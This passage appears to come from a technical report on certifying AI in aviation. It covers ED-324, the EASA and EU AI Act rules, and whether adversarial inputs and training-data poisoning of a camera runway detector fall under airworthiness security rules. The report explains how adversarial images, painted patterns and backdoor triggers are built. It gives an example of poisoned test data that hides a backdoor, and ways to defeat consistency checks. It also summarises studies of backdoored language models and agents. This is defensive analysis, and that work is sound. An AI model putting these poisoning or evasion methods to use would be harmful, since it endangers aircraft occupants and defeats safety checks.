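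The joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, dates from 2019. Its certification standard will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September, including from non-members who registered. In slides presented that September, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

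The committee describes ED-324 as a standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI. Neither its title nor these announcements mention security. EUROCAE's work list contains a separate draft report on information security concerns in developing AI-based aviation systems, with a target date of 31 December 2026. That suggests the committee is keeping at least part of its work on attacks separate from the main standard. ED-324 could still contain some security provisions, so the list alone doesn't prove that the committee rejected the association's request.

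A separate report would give the association much less than it asked for. Reports from these committees set no requirements, and the FAA has said that it can't use them for its advisory circulars. Requirements may also come years after a report on "concerns". The machine-learning committee published its general statement of concerns about AI in April 2021, five years before the target date for ED-324. If security requirements also came five years after their own report, they would be published in late 2031.

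The committee has an earlier opportunity in June 2027, when supporting information for ED-324 is due according to its work list. This information could explain how to combine the learning process with the security work in DO-356A. It would help applicants but would not create objectives that they had to meet.

### EASA's AI proposal and its planned successor

EASA began turning its concept papers into regulatory material on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA says they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and are meant to work across aviation.

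EASA told Halldale that the proposed framework classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the required assurance to the safety impact. It initially limits how critical an AI system may be. It also rules out learning during operation in certified environments, so a developer would retrain the runway detector offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

According to RTCA's minutes of December 2025, EASA told the airworthiness security committee that the proposal did not cover cybersecurity. However, the terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on the second issue of the concept paper, which contains the three security objectives.

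Other public accounts are consistent with the minutes. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the subjects of the guidance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) divided its AI framework into four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight, and ethics. Security was not one of them, although EASA acknowledged that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats.

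AI assurance could still provide some protection against attack. EASA includes robustness testing in that theme, and its concept paper placed tests with adversarial cases under learning assurance. A developer might therefore have to test the runway detector on deliberately misleading images even if the proposal has no security chapter. AI assurance is less likely to cover poisoning, because ordinary data quality checks are designed to find mistakes and gaps and may miss labels that an attacker has altered to look plausible.

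EASA has not publicly committed itself to a date for the security work on data sets that it was considering.

A second proposal is supposed to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but in September EASA did not list it among its recent work. The evidence about its security content conflicts. According to the December 2025 minutes, it will add organisational requirements but none on information security. However, the terms of reference list Regulation 2023/203, one of the two Part-IS regulations, among the rules EASA intends to amend.

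The amendment might be minor, such as adding a reference to AI. The list also omits Regulation 2022/1645, the Part-IS regulation for design and production organisations. If EASA kept to the list, an airline that operates the runway detector could get new security duties while the company that trained it did not. That would be strange for training-data poisoning, which happens before the airline receives the detector.

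The comment period on the first proposal ended in February 2026. According to the minutes, the Aerospace Industries Association intended to take part, which gave it a chance to repeat to the regulator its request for security provisions.

### The EU AI Act and its draft security standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph deals with attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. No current airworthiness rule contains a comparable list.

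Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. A manufacturer of runway detectors therefore has to watch for new aviation rules rather than apply Article 15 as if it were part of CS-25.

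The duty to take requirements "into account" leaves EASA free to add AI-specific security rules or to conclude that CS 25.1319, AMC 20-42 and Part-IS already achieve what Article 15 requires. The second option would explain how a proposal can respond to the AI Act without covering cybersecurity, though EASA hasn't publicly given that explanation. It would also commit EASA to much of the technology-neutral view, despite the gaps the agency identified in its concept paper.

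The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It originally set August 2027 as the date for high-risk systems that form part of regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. For aircraft, the date EASA's own material takes effect matters more, because the requirements will reach applicants through that material.

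CEN-CENELEC is drafting a standard, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, that gives a detailed method for meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, about eight months behind schedule, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. That presumption would not extend to CS 25.1319.

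The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems. Applied to poisoned runway labels, these might take the following form:

| Aim | Possible measure for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit who can change a label, and require a second person to approve changes |
| Detect | Compare a sample of stored labels with fresh ones made by trusted staff |
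| Respond | Stop training and isolate the affected images |
| Resolve | Restore clean labels and retrain the network |
| Control | Use an independent monitor to limit the effect of a wrong position |

CEN-CENELEC also includes tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, and exercises in which a team combines several kinds of attack. Testers must consider how much the attacker knows about the model. This would matter for the runway detector, because an attacker with a copy of it may find a misleading pattern far more easily than one who has only seen its camera.

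The draft is closer to what the Aerospace Industries Association wanted than any published aviation standard on the subject is. It doesn't deal with ordinary computer security, so a manufacturer could use it alongside DO-356A. A provider may replace a technique with another measure if the technique isn't reasonably attainable and the provider can justify the choice. But the draft applies to AI in general and doesn't connect its measures to threat conditions or SALs, so an aviation authority would still have to decide how much evidence to require for a minor effect and how much for a catastrophic one.

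### Where the views part

An attacker can paint a pattern beside a runway without entering a computer or changing a file, so the technology-neutral view covers this attack only if the painting counts as an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI). EASA's concept paper avoids much of that argument by listing evasion as a threat for the applicant to consider. Article 15 of the EU AI Act describes an attack by its effect on the system's outputs, which fits the painted pattern well. It fits a bribed labeller less easily, because a worker with permission to edit the labels may not be an "unauthorised third party". Part-IS can cover the labeller under its broad notion of information security, so neither the AI Act's terms nor the aviation rules' terms are broader in every case.

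The views also differ on who is responsible before an aircraft exists. If existing rules are enough, Part-IS protects the labels, and a start-up without an aviation approval has to follow Part-IS practices only if a customer requires it. Under IS-01, the applicant for certification would have to account for the data sets, whoever made them. An aircraft manufacturer would then need evidence from the start-up and perhaps from its labelling contractor. The association's approach would give all of them one standard to write into their contracts, but would not by itself make that standard compulsory.

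Changing the model raises a similar problem. An applicant can use the existing change impact analysis for a retrained detector, but it has to decide which earlier evidence is still valid when every weight may have changed. EASA considers that authorities may need new criteria for classifying changes to AI-related designs as major or minor. EASA's warning about degrading protection also applies to a detector that nobody has changed, because a new attack technique can weaken it. Under the technology-neutral view, this would be another threat to assess in service, but the airline can't install a simple patch if the only remedy is to retrain the network.

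Whether the existing rules are enough depends largely on whether anyone can rate the risk of an attack on a learned component. The technology-neutral view works best where conventional measures, such as the navigation monitor, provide most of the protection, because the applicant can rate those with the existing factors. EASA's objectives require the applicant to reduce AI-specific risks to an acceptable level, but they don't include a scale for measuring how well a network resists attack. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines risk partly by the probability of an incident, whereas AMC 20-42 uses the difficulty of the attack. A developer could therefore complete the draft's tests and still not know how many points the runway detector should get in an airworthiness security assessment.

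## Whether an adversarial input counts as an unauthorized electronic interaction

CS 25.1319 requires protection only from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs). If an attack isn't an IUEI, a manufacturer can leave it out of the threat scenarios, and refutation testers have no reason to try it. EASA's concept paper lists evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, but the paper is not a rule. For many applicants, whether an adversarial input counts therefore depends on how they and the authority read the definition of an IUEI.

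### How an adversarial input works

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters until the loss is small. An attacker can run the same kind of calculation the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image until the loss is large:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over *δ*, with |*δⱼ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *j*

As in the training formula, *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the network's output on image *x* with parameters *θ*, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the loss. The attacker chooses *δ*, a list of changes with one entry *δⱼ* for each pixel. The limit *ε* caps the size of every entry. If *ε* is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original and altered images.

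An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer picks a target output *t* and instead minimises the distance ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) − *t*‖ under the same limit. For the runway detector, *t* might be the four corner positions that the camera would see from 25 metres further left.

Small changes to an input can fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose one step in a network multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001 and sums the results. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out and moves the sum by about 0.01. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the sum moves by 10. Real networks stack many such steps, so the arithmetic is more complicated, but a network can still pass tests with ordinary camera noise and fail on chosen noise of the same size.

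An attacker with white-box access, meaning a copy of the network, can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. An attacker with only black-box access has to try inputs and watch the outputs, or design a pattern against a similar network and hope it also works on the target.

Someone who paints or prints a pattern can't set individual pixels and doesn't know exactly where the camera will be. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, solve this version of the problem for decals on vehicles. In simplified form it is:

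minimise E[*J*(*f*(*R*(*x*, *p*, *g*, *c*); *θ*))] over *p* in *P*

The attacker chooses the pattern *p* from *P*, the set of patterns that fit the surface, use colours a printer can reproduce and are coarse enough for the camera to resolve. *R* is the image the camera would record from position *g* with the pattern added to scene *x*, given variations *c* in printing and light. *J* is low when the network makes the error the attacker wants. E is the average over scenes, positions and variations, so the pattern has to work across many views.

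Camera resolution severely limits which adversarial patterns could work near a runway. At 3 kilometres, one pixel of the runway detector's camera covers about half a metre across the runway. The same pixel covers about 10 metres along the runway, because an aircraft on a normal 3-degree approach sees the ground at a shallow angle. An effective pattern would have to be large and coarse, more like extra runway markings than a poster.

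Suppose an attacker gets the landing system's camera to capture an adversarial image. The landing computer's signature check still passes because nobody has changed the parameter file. The network filter has nothing to block, since the camera sends a genuine image in the right format, and the computer performs every multiplication correctly. The weakness lies in how the trained weights respond to certain images, and there may be no single fault to fix, whereas attacks on conventional software usually exploit a mistake, such as a missing check, that a programmer can find and repair.

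### Four attacks on the runway detector

All four attacks below involve deliberate human action. The question is whether they also involve unauthorized interference with information or aircraft system interfaces, and whether an exclusion applies.

The published exclusions differ. The scope of DO-356A includes "forged data" and the effects of external systems, but excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance". In one proposal, the FAA gives electromagnetic jamming as an example of a physical attack in a footnote, but lists physical attacks and jamming separately in its discussion of section 25.1319. AMC 20-42 has no exclusion of its own, and EASA refers readers to a EUROCAE glossary, ER-013, for its terminology.

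Malicious code on a device between the camera and the landing computer could alter pixels as the image crosses the data bus. This is unauthorized modification of information, so it is an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) under every version of the definition. The case is slightly less clear if the attacker splices a device into the camera cable, because the FAA leaves sabotage such as wire-cutting to other agencies. But a device that covertly rewrites data has a different effect from a cut wire, so the applicant should still count the altered data as an IUEI.

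Suppose a version of the runway detector receives the assigned runway by data link and uses it to decide which part of the image to search. An attacker sends a false message naming the parallel runway. DO-356A covers forged data, and the FAA lists satellite communications and the digital data in GPS signals among the sources of vulnerability.

The argument for exclusion comes from the 2014 edition of DO-356, which left out services managed by national agencies, including GPS, air traffic control communications and ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. The scope statement of the 2018 edition no longer contains that list, although the process standard, DO-326A, still excludes such services. The two can be reconciled if the applicant isn't responsible for securing the air traffic control network but is responsible for how the aircraft handles a false message from it.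 On that reading, a forged message is in scope, but drowning out the genuine message with radio noise is out of scope because it is jamming.

An attacker near the runway could shine a pattern of light into the aircraft's camera during the approach. Some camera sensors respond to infrared light, which people can't see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a study of image recognition on the ground, describes equipment that costs under $50 and takes tens of seconds to deploy. Aiming at a moving airliner from hundreds of metres away would be much harder.

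This attack could be included because the camera is an aircraft interface and the attacker uses it without permission to insert false information. A projected image is arguably forged data in optical form, and the projector is an external system. However, light is electromagnetic radiation, so the exclusion for "electromagnetic disturbance" could cover the attack. The FAA's narrower term, "jamming", fits a beam that blinds the camera but not one that makes it record a plausible false runway edge. Under the FAA's wording, the same projector could therefore carry out an excluded attack at full power and an included one at low power.

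An attacker could paint a pattern near the runway, which would reach the aircraft only as ordinary daylight. An applicant who wants to leave this attack out of the security assessment can argue that paint isn't electronic, that nobody has gained access to anything, and that the camera is supposed to film the ground. It is also unclear whether the attack is "unauthorized". Painting inside the airport fence needs the airport's permission, but someone who owns a barn under the approach path may be free to paint its roof.

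The opposite case relies on a change in the definition's wording. An earlier version, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, referred to "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces". The 2018 definition drops both uses of "electronic", so it covers information of any kind, and a pattern that shifts the calculated position corrupts the aircraft's information. The exclusion of physical attacks may not apply either, because paint doesn't damage the aircraft as cut wires or contaminated fuel would, or block a signal as jamming does.

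That argument is reasonable, but the FAA's footnote counts jamming as a physical attack, so an attack can apparently be physical even if nobody touches the aircraft. The term being defined is also "electronic interaction", which most engineers would probably not use for paint. The more natural reading of the definition excludes the painted pattern.

| Part of the definition | Altered pixels | Forged message | Projected light | Painted pattern |
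|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends partly on who controls the surface |
| Affects information or an interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a camera lens counts as an interface | Only by changing what the camera films |
| Excluded as a physical attack | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Excluded as jamming or disturbance | No | Only if it just blocks the signal | Yes if it blinds the camera, otherwise arguable | No |
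| Result | Inside | Inside | Arguable | Arguable, probably outside |

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a related attack that more clearly shows what the physical exclusion covers. Scratches on a camera's optics turn bright lights into misleading streaks. Someone who scratches the runway detector's lens has damaged the aircraft, so inspection and guarded parking are the obvious protections. A painted pattern stays in one place and affects every aircraft that films it, so mechanics can't find it by examining an aircraft.

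RTCA directs readers to aviation security documents, such as Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, for the safety aspects of physical attacks. That makes sense for a bomb or a cut cable, but airport security staff would have no way of knowing that a pattern painted on a barn roof affects a particular neural network. The applicant could exclude the pattern because it is physical, and the airport could ignore it because it seems harmless.

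AMC 20-42 gives an authority some room to close this gap. EASA wants the assessment to show that there are no identifiable vulnerabilities, or none that anyone can exploit to create an unacceptable hazard. A model's known tendency to misread certain patterns seems to be an identifiable vulnerability. But the same passage limits the assessment to IUEIs, so EASA would still have to interpret that term to include adversarial inputs or write a special condition.

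### Experiments on runways and other aerial images

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), Theau and Ducoffe, of Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, tested a system very like the runway detector. A network finds a runway's four corners, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers digitally rotated images by up to 30 degrees, to imitate a banking aircraft, and altered the contrast, then searched for the combination that caused the largest position error.

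The search needed only the system's outputs. It repeatedly divided the range of rotations and contrasts into boxes and concentrated on those that could still contain the worst case. Within ten rounds it ruled out more than 80% of the range, and it found position errors above the 1,000-metre limit that Theau and Ducoffe set. A standard white-box attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, often did worse than trying random values.

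This was a digital test on 100 images. The 1,000-metre limit is more than 40 times the distance from the centreline to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway, so staying under it would not make a landing safe. Even on 1,000 unaltered images, the system's median position error with a standard solver was 201 metres, far too large for landing. The experiment shows that ordinary changes in an image can produce extreme errors in this kind of system, but it can't establish the failure rate of a certified one. It also did not simulate an attacker, because banking and changes in light occur in normal flight.

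In a second experiment, *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulated an attack on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a simple controller used these estimates to steer. The attacker had white-box access and could change each input value by at most 0.021. In the published example, the attack steered the unprotected aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline and off the runway.

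The result is relevant to the data-bus attack because the attacker altered pixels directly. It comes from one trajectory in a flight simulator, so it does not measure a success rate. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, which gave the network far less information than a landing camera would.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) used patterned umbrellas to mislead drones that follow a person. Such a drone typically keeps its distance by holding constant the size of the box that its tracking network draws around the target. The umbrella makes the network draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer to compensate. With white-box access, the attack succeeded in 100% of physical tests on a drone the team had built. It also affected three commercial drone models whose networks the team had not seen, and demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed.

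These results show that a printed object can control a flying machine whose electronics are intact. In the tests, the camera was mostly within 20 metres of the target, and the control system relied on the size of one bounding box. A camera on an airliner films a runway from kilometres away, and the airliner moves much faster and has other instruments and a crew.

Shrestha and colleagues got much weaker results with printed decals. They had white-box access to two networks that recognise vehicles from above, and used simulated images to design decals that would hide a vehicle. On one of those networks, the success rate in nearly overhead views fell from 69.1% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all views it was 12.7%, but much of that effect came from covering part of the vehicle, since a plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

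Much of this weakness comes from requiring one pattern to work everywhere. When Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded, but a single decal for all vehicles worked on only 41.7% of the same images. An attacker who can alter a camera's data frame by frame therefore has a large advantage over one who relies on a single painted pattern.

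For the physical test, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attacks succeeded at distances equivalent to the simulated altitudes. If the true success rate were *q*, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − *q*)²¹, which falls to 5% when *q* is 13.3%, so the test can't rule out the 12.1% rate the team found in simulation. One attack did succeed at a closer range than the simulation covered.

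An earlier paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), supports the same conclusion. Printed patches completely failed to cause errors in vehicle detection from above, though the paper did not claim that every physical attack would fail.

The viewing angle makes these results hard to apply to a runway. The decals of Shrestha and colleagues stopped working when the camera was more than 60 degrees from directly overhead, and an aircraft on a 3-degree approach views the ground at about 87 degrees from overhead. But the team designed its decals for overhead views, whereas an attacker at an airport would design for the shallow angle. The attacker would also know the approach path in advance, because every landing aircraft follows nearly the same one. None of these experiments tested a painted pattern against a full-size aircraft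 during an approach, so the likelihood of success is unknown.

### Treating adversarial inputs as a robustness problem

Engineers could avoid the argument over definitions by treating a misleading pattern as one more condition the network must tolerate. The developer already has to show that the runway detector works despite shadows, tyre marks and faded paint. A deliberate pattern is also made of light and dark areas on the ground, and it affects the aircraft the same way whoever put it there. The people who test robustness also understand the network better than most security staff do.

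EASA partly supports this approach, since its concept paper places tests with adversarial cases under learning assurance rather than information security. Research on runway detection often does the same. *VerifIoU* (2024), for example, defines a "stability" property without mentioning attackers. Under this property, the network should still find the runway and draw a tight box around it despite any disturbance that experts consider plausible.

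The difficulty is in deciding what is plausible. A safety assessment weights each condition by how often it occurs:

*P*(*F*) = Σ *P*(*c*) *P*(*F* | *c*)

Here *F* is a dangerous failure of the detector, *c* is a condition such as a pattern of marks on the ground, *P*(*c*) is how often that condition arises, and *P*(*F* | *c*) is the chance of failure when it does. An attacker doesn't wait for the condition to arise. The attacker picks the worst one from *A*, the set of conditions that the attacker can create, so the relevant number is:

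max *P*(*F* | *c*) over *c* in *A*

Suppose a certain pattern would appear by chance in one of every trillion landings, and the detector fails half the time when the pattern is present. The pattern adds 0.5 failures per trillion landings to the average failure rate, which a safety engineer could reasonably ignore. If someone paints the pattern beside a runway, the detector fails on half the approaches to that runway. A second detector running the same network would not help much, because the pattern would probably make both fail.

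A robustness test can measure the worst case instead of the average. Theau and Ducoffe call a system robust only if its largest error stays within the safety limit over the whole range of permitted changes. But the engineers choose that range, and in this case it covered only changes in rotation and contrast. A painted pattern lies outside it, so even a perfect score would not show whether the system can withstand that attack.

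The classification therefore affects what people look for, even if they use the same tests:

| Question | As a robustness matter | As a security matter |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions to test? | Those that weather, wear and flight can produce | Those that an attacker could create |
| What makes a condition less important? | It is rare | It is difficult to create |
| When should engineers repeat the work? | When the design or its operating conditions change | Also when someone discovers a new attack |
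| What follows a strange reading in service? | A search for a fault or an unusual condition | Also a search for a deliberate cause |

It is probably best for security analysts to list what an attacker could project, print or transmit, and for the learning assurance team to test the network against that list. EASA's concept paper comes close to this division of work because it also lists evasion as a security threat. If a manufacturer treats adversarial inputs purely as a robustness problem, it has no obvious reason to draw up a list of possible attacks. Treating them purely as a security problem may leave it with nobody who can run the tests.

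### Whether cross-checks make the classification unimportant

If other equipment limits the effect of a wrong output, the aircraft is safe whatever caused the error. The satellite navigation monitor, which warns the crew when two positions differ by more than 8 metres, works equally well whether the cause is fog, a software fault or a painted pattern. A designer with such a monitor might see little point in debating whether a painted pattern counts as an "electronic" interaction.

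Rober and colleagues propose a filter to limit the effect without a second source of position. It calculates every position the aircraft could be in if an attacker changed each input value by at most *ε*, and overrides the steering whenever one of those positions could lead off the runway. With the filter, the taxiing aircraft stayed on the runway under the same attack.

The protection depends on *ε*, though. It works against attacks that change many pixels slightly, but a painted pattern changes a few pixels a great deal. Raising *ε* enough to cover such a pattern would make the range of possible positions so wide that the filter might never allow a normal approach.

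Checks on the network's own outputs have a different weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a technique from satellite navigation receivers to detect and reject faulty outputs. The technique uses more measurements than the calculation needs, so one bad measurement disagrees with the others. If a pattern moved only one runway corner, the four corners would no longer fit the shape of a runway, and the check could reject them.

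A careful attacker would move all four runway corners. For a runway 3 kilometres long whose near end is 3 kilometres from the aircraft, moving the two near corners by 20 pixels and the two far corners by 10 produces almost exactly the view from 10 metres to one side. The corners stay consistent with each other, so the check would not reject them. Getting a painted pattern to move four corners by chosen amounts would be very hard, but an attacker on the data bus could do it easily. Xie and colleagues anticipated this kind of defence and designed their umbrella patterns to keep the false boxes consistent over space and time.

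Monitors that check operating conditions may also miss the pattern. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists the conditions assumed for a vision-based landing system, including clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and no second runway that fits the approach. A pattern painted on a nearby roof does not violate any of these conditions.

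Cross-checks are therefore most convincing when they use an independent measurement, such as a satellite position or a radio beam. Attackers can forge those signals too, but they would have to deceive both sources in the same direction at the same time, which is much harder. The designer can claim this benefit only after considering a threat scenario in which an attacker tries to deceive both, even if everyone agrees to call the painted pattern a robustness problem.

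Even when the monitor works, an attacker can still disrupt landings. If the pattern makes the camera and the satellite receiver disagree on every approach, every crew relying on the detector has to abandon the landing. The analysts who assessed the landing computer rated loss of position as major rather than catastrophic, so the monitor has greatly reduced the harm. They might rate it higher if there were fog, several aircraft were short of fuel, and the same pattern were beside the only available runway.

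## Where training-data poisoning falls

An attacker who can alter a runway detector's training data can choose a pattern in advance, and the developer's own training program will then train the network to respond to it. The pattern can be as simple as a coloured rectangle that a network trained on clean data would ignore. Without access to the training data, an attacker who paints a pattern beside a runway has to exploit whatever weaknesses ordinary training left in the detector.

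### How poisoning works

The training program adjusts the parameters *θ* to shrink the average loss over *N* images. Suppose an attacker has altered some of the examples. If *C* is the set of clean examples and *P* the set of poisoned ones, the program now minimises:

(1/*N*) [Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*) over *C* + Σ *L*(*f*(*xⱼ′*; *θ*), *yⱼ′*) over *P*]

The program treats both sums alike. What the network learns from the poisoned examples depends on whether anything visible sets them apart.

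Suppose the attacker moves the corner labels 20 pixels to the left in a random 5% of the images and leaves the images unchanged. Nothing in an image then shows that its label is false. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for images that look alike is their average label, which is only 1 pixel too far left, or half a metre at 3 kilometres. To do serious damage this way, the attacker would have to alter a large share of the labels, and the damage would show up in any test with correct labels.

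The attacker could also add an orange rectangle to each of those images. The network can then make both sums small by placing the corners correctly when there is no rectangle and 20 pixels too far left when there is one. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor and the rectangle its trigger. The same number of false labels now produces a 20-pixel error, but only when the attacker wants it.

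Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of attack on small images of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from each collection. Giving 20% of the digits random wrong labels cut one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 83%, though another lost less than one percentage point. For the backdoor, they put a white square in the corner of 5 to 20% of the images and gave those images the same label. Accuracy on clean digits changed by less than 1.2 percentage points, yet the classifiers assigned at least 96.7% of images with the square to the attacker's class. These classifiers are much simpler than a camera network, but the experiment shows that a model can have normal accuracy on clean images and still contain a backdoor.

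### A runway detector that passes its tests

Suppose the developer has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from other airports. The detector passes if its sideways error is below 3 metres on at least 99% of the test images. An intruder with a stolen password edits 500 training images, or 1% of the set. In each, the intruder adds an orange rectangle, 10 metres wide and 30 metres long, on the ground beside the runway, and moves the corner labels to match the view from 25 metres to one side. All figures are illustrative.

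| Images | Network trained on clean data: share within 3 metres | Poisoned network: share within 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images without the rectangle | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 200 images with the rectangle | 99.0% | 4.0% |

The developer sees only the first row, because nobody has a reason to photograph runways with orange rectangles beside them. If such a rectangle appeared by chance in one image in a million, a set of 10,000 test images would have about a 1% chance of containing one. Even if it did, one extra failure would lower the score only from 99.40% to 99.39%.

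If the intruder also alters 100 of the test images in the same way, the poisoned network still scores about 99.4%, because its outputs match the false labels. A clean network places those corners correctly, but the test counts these 100 correct answers as errors. Its score falls to 98.4%, so it fails the test that the poisoned network passes.

Months or years later, someone lays an orange sheet beside a runway and the detector reports positions wrong by 25 metres, enough to put the aircraft on the grass. The satellite navigation monitor would still catch the error, but without an independent source of position, nothing on the aircraft would look faulty.

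### How much poisoned data an attack needs

The largest experiments on this question concern language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

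The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, and the additional clean text gave no protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

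The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the model is meant to learn from them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a backdoor that made them take a hidden harmful action. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. Training loss did not indicate whether the attack had worked, since four runs ended with almost identical losses but had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

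Vision researchers usually report the share of training examples that were poisoned instead of the number, which makes comparison difficult. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about pictures did not acquire the backdoor when 0.1% of its training examples were poisoned. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that attack success against YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, levelled off once the share passed 0.9%. At 1%, some of the image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) responded to only 40 to 70% of triggers. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had done poorly at 1% worked reliably at about 5%.

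There are good reasons to doubt that the figure of 250 carries over to runway images. A text trigger is identical every time, whereas a physical object appears in camera images at different sizes and in different light. The runway detector also has to output four exact positions, which is a different task from writing gibberish or choosing a category. If the figure did carry over, 250 images would be 0.5% of a 50,000-image set, between the 0.1% that failed and the 0.9% that worked.

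Object detectors, which locate things as well as name them, can be harder to poison than the classifiers suggest. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tried to make four detectors overlook traffic signs marked with a blue square. When they altered only the training data, by deleting the labels of marked signs, the attack hid 94% of marked signs from one detector but only 4% from another. Poisoning more of the data either didn't help or reduced ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data alone was more effective in some cases, and made YOLOv5, a later version of the YOLO detector, mistake marked signs for another type 97% of the time.

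The results changed when Dunnett and colleagues also controlled the training program and added a penalty for detecting marked signs correctly. All four detectors then missed about 93% or more of the marked signs. On photographs of real signs with a physical marker, the figure was between 60% and 85%. This suggests that a dishonest training contractor is a greater danger than someone who can only edit images.

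Changing distance is a further obstacle on an approach, because the orange rectangle would grow from about 19 by 3 pixels at 3 kilometres to 57 by 9 at 1 kilometre. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a trigger of one size, in one corner of the image. The trigger worked up to 87% of the time at that size and place, but noticeably less often at other sizes. With smaller triggers, success averaged about 4% across positions throughout the image. The researchers overcame this by using photographs of a mug at many sizes, angles and positions. An intruder attacking the runway detector would likewise have to vary the rectangle's size, but could keep it in the same place relative to the runway.

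Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest aviation experiment, a drone study titled *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*. They filmed landing pads from the air and extracted more than 5,000 images. They then put a small chessboard pattern in 30% of the training images, roughly 900, and gave those images false labels. The trained network correctly classified 96.4% of clean images but only 73.3% of images with the pattern.

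The backdoor was weak for so much poisoned data, since the network still answered correctly on most triggered images. The paper also gives no score for an unpoisoned network on the same triggered images, so some of the drop may come from the pattern covering part of the pad. Lane detection on roads is closer to the runway detector's task, because it involves finding lines in a scene. *6DAttack* (2025) describes an earlier attack on lane detection in which ordinary objects such as traffic cones acted as triggers.

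### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer might hope to examine the finished network and rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is sometimes impossible. They considered classifiers with two possible answers, +1 and −1. A malicious trainer produces a classifier *h* and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input *x* into a nearly identical input *x′* such that:

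*h*(*x′*) = −*h*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier.

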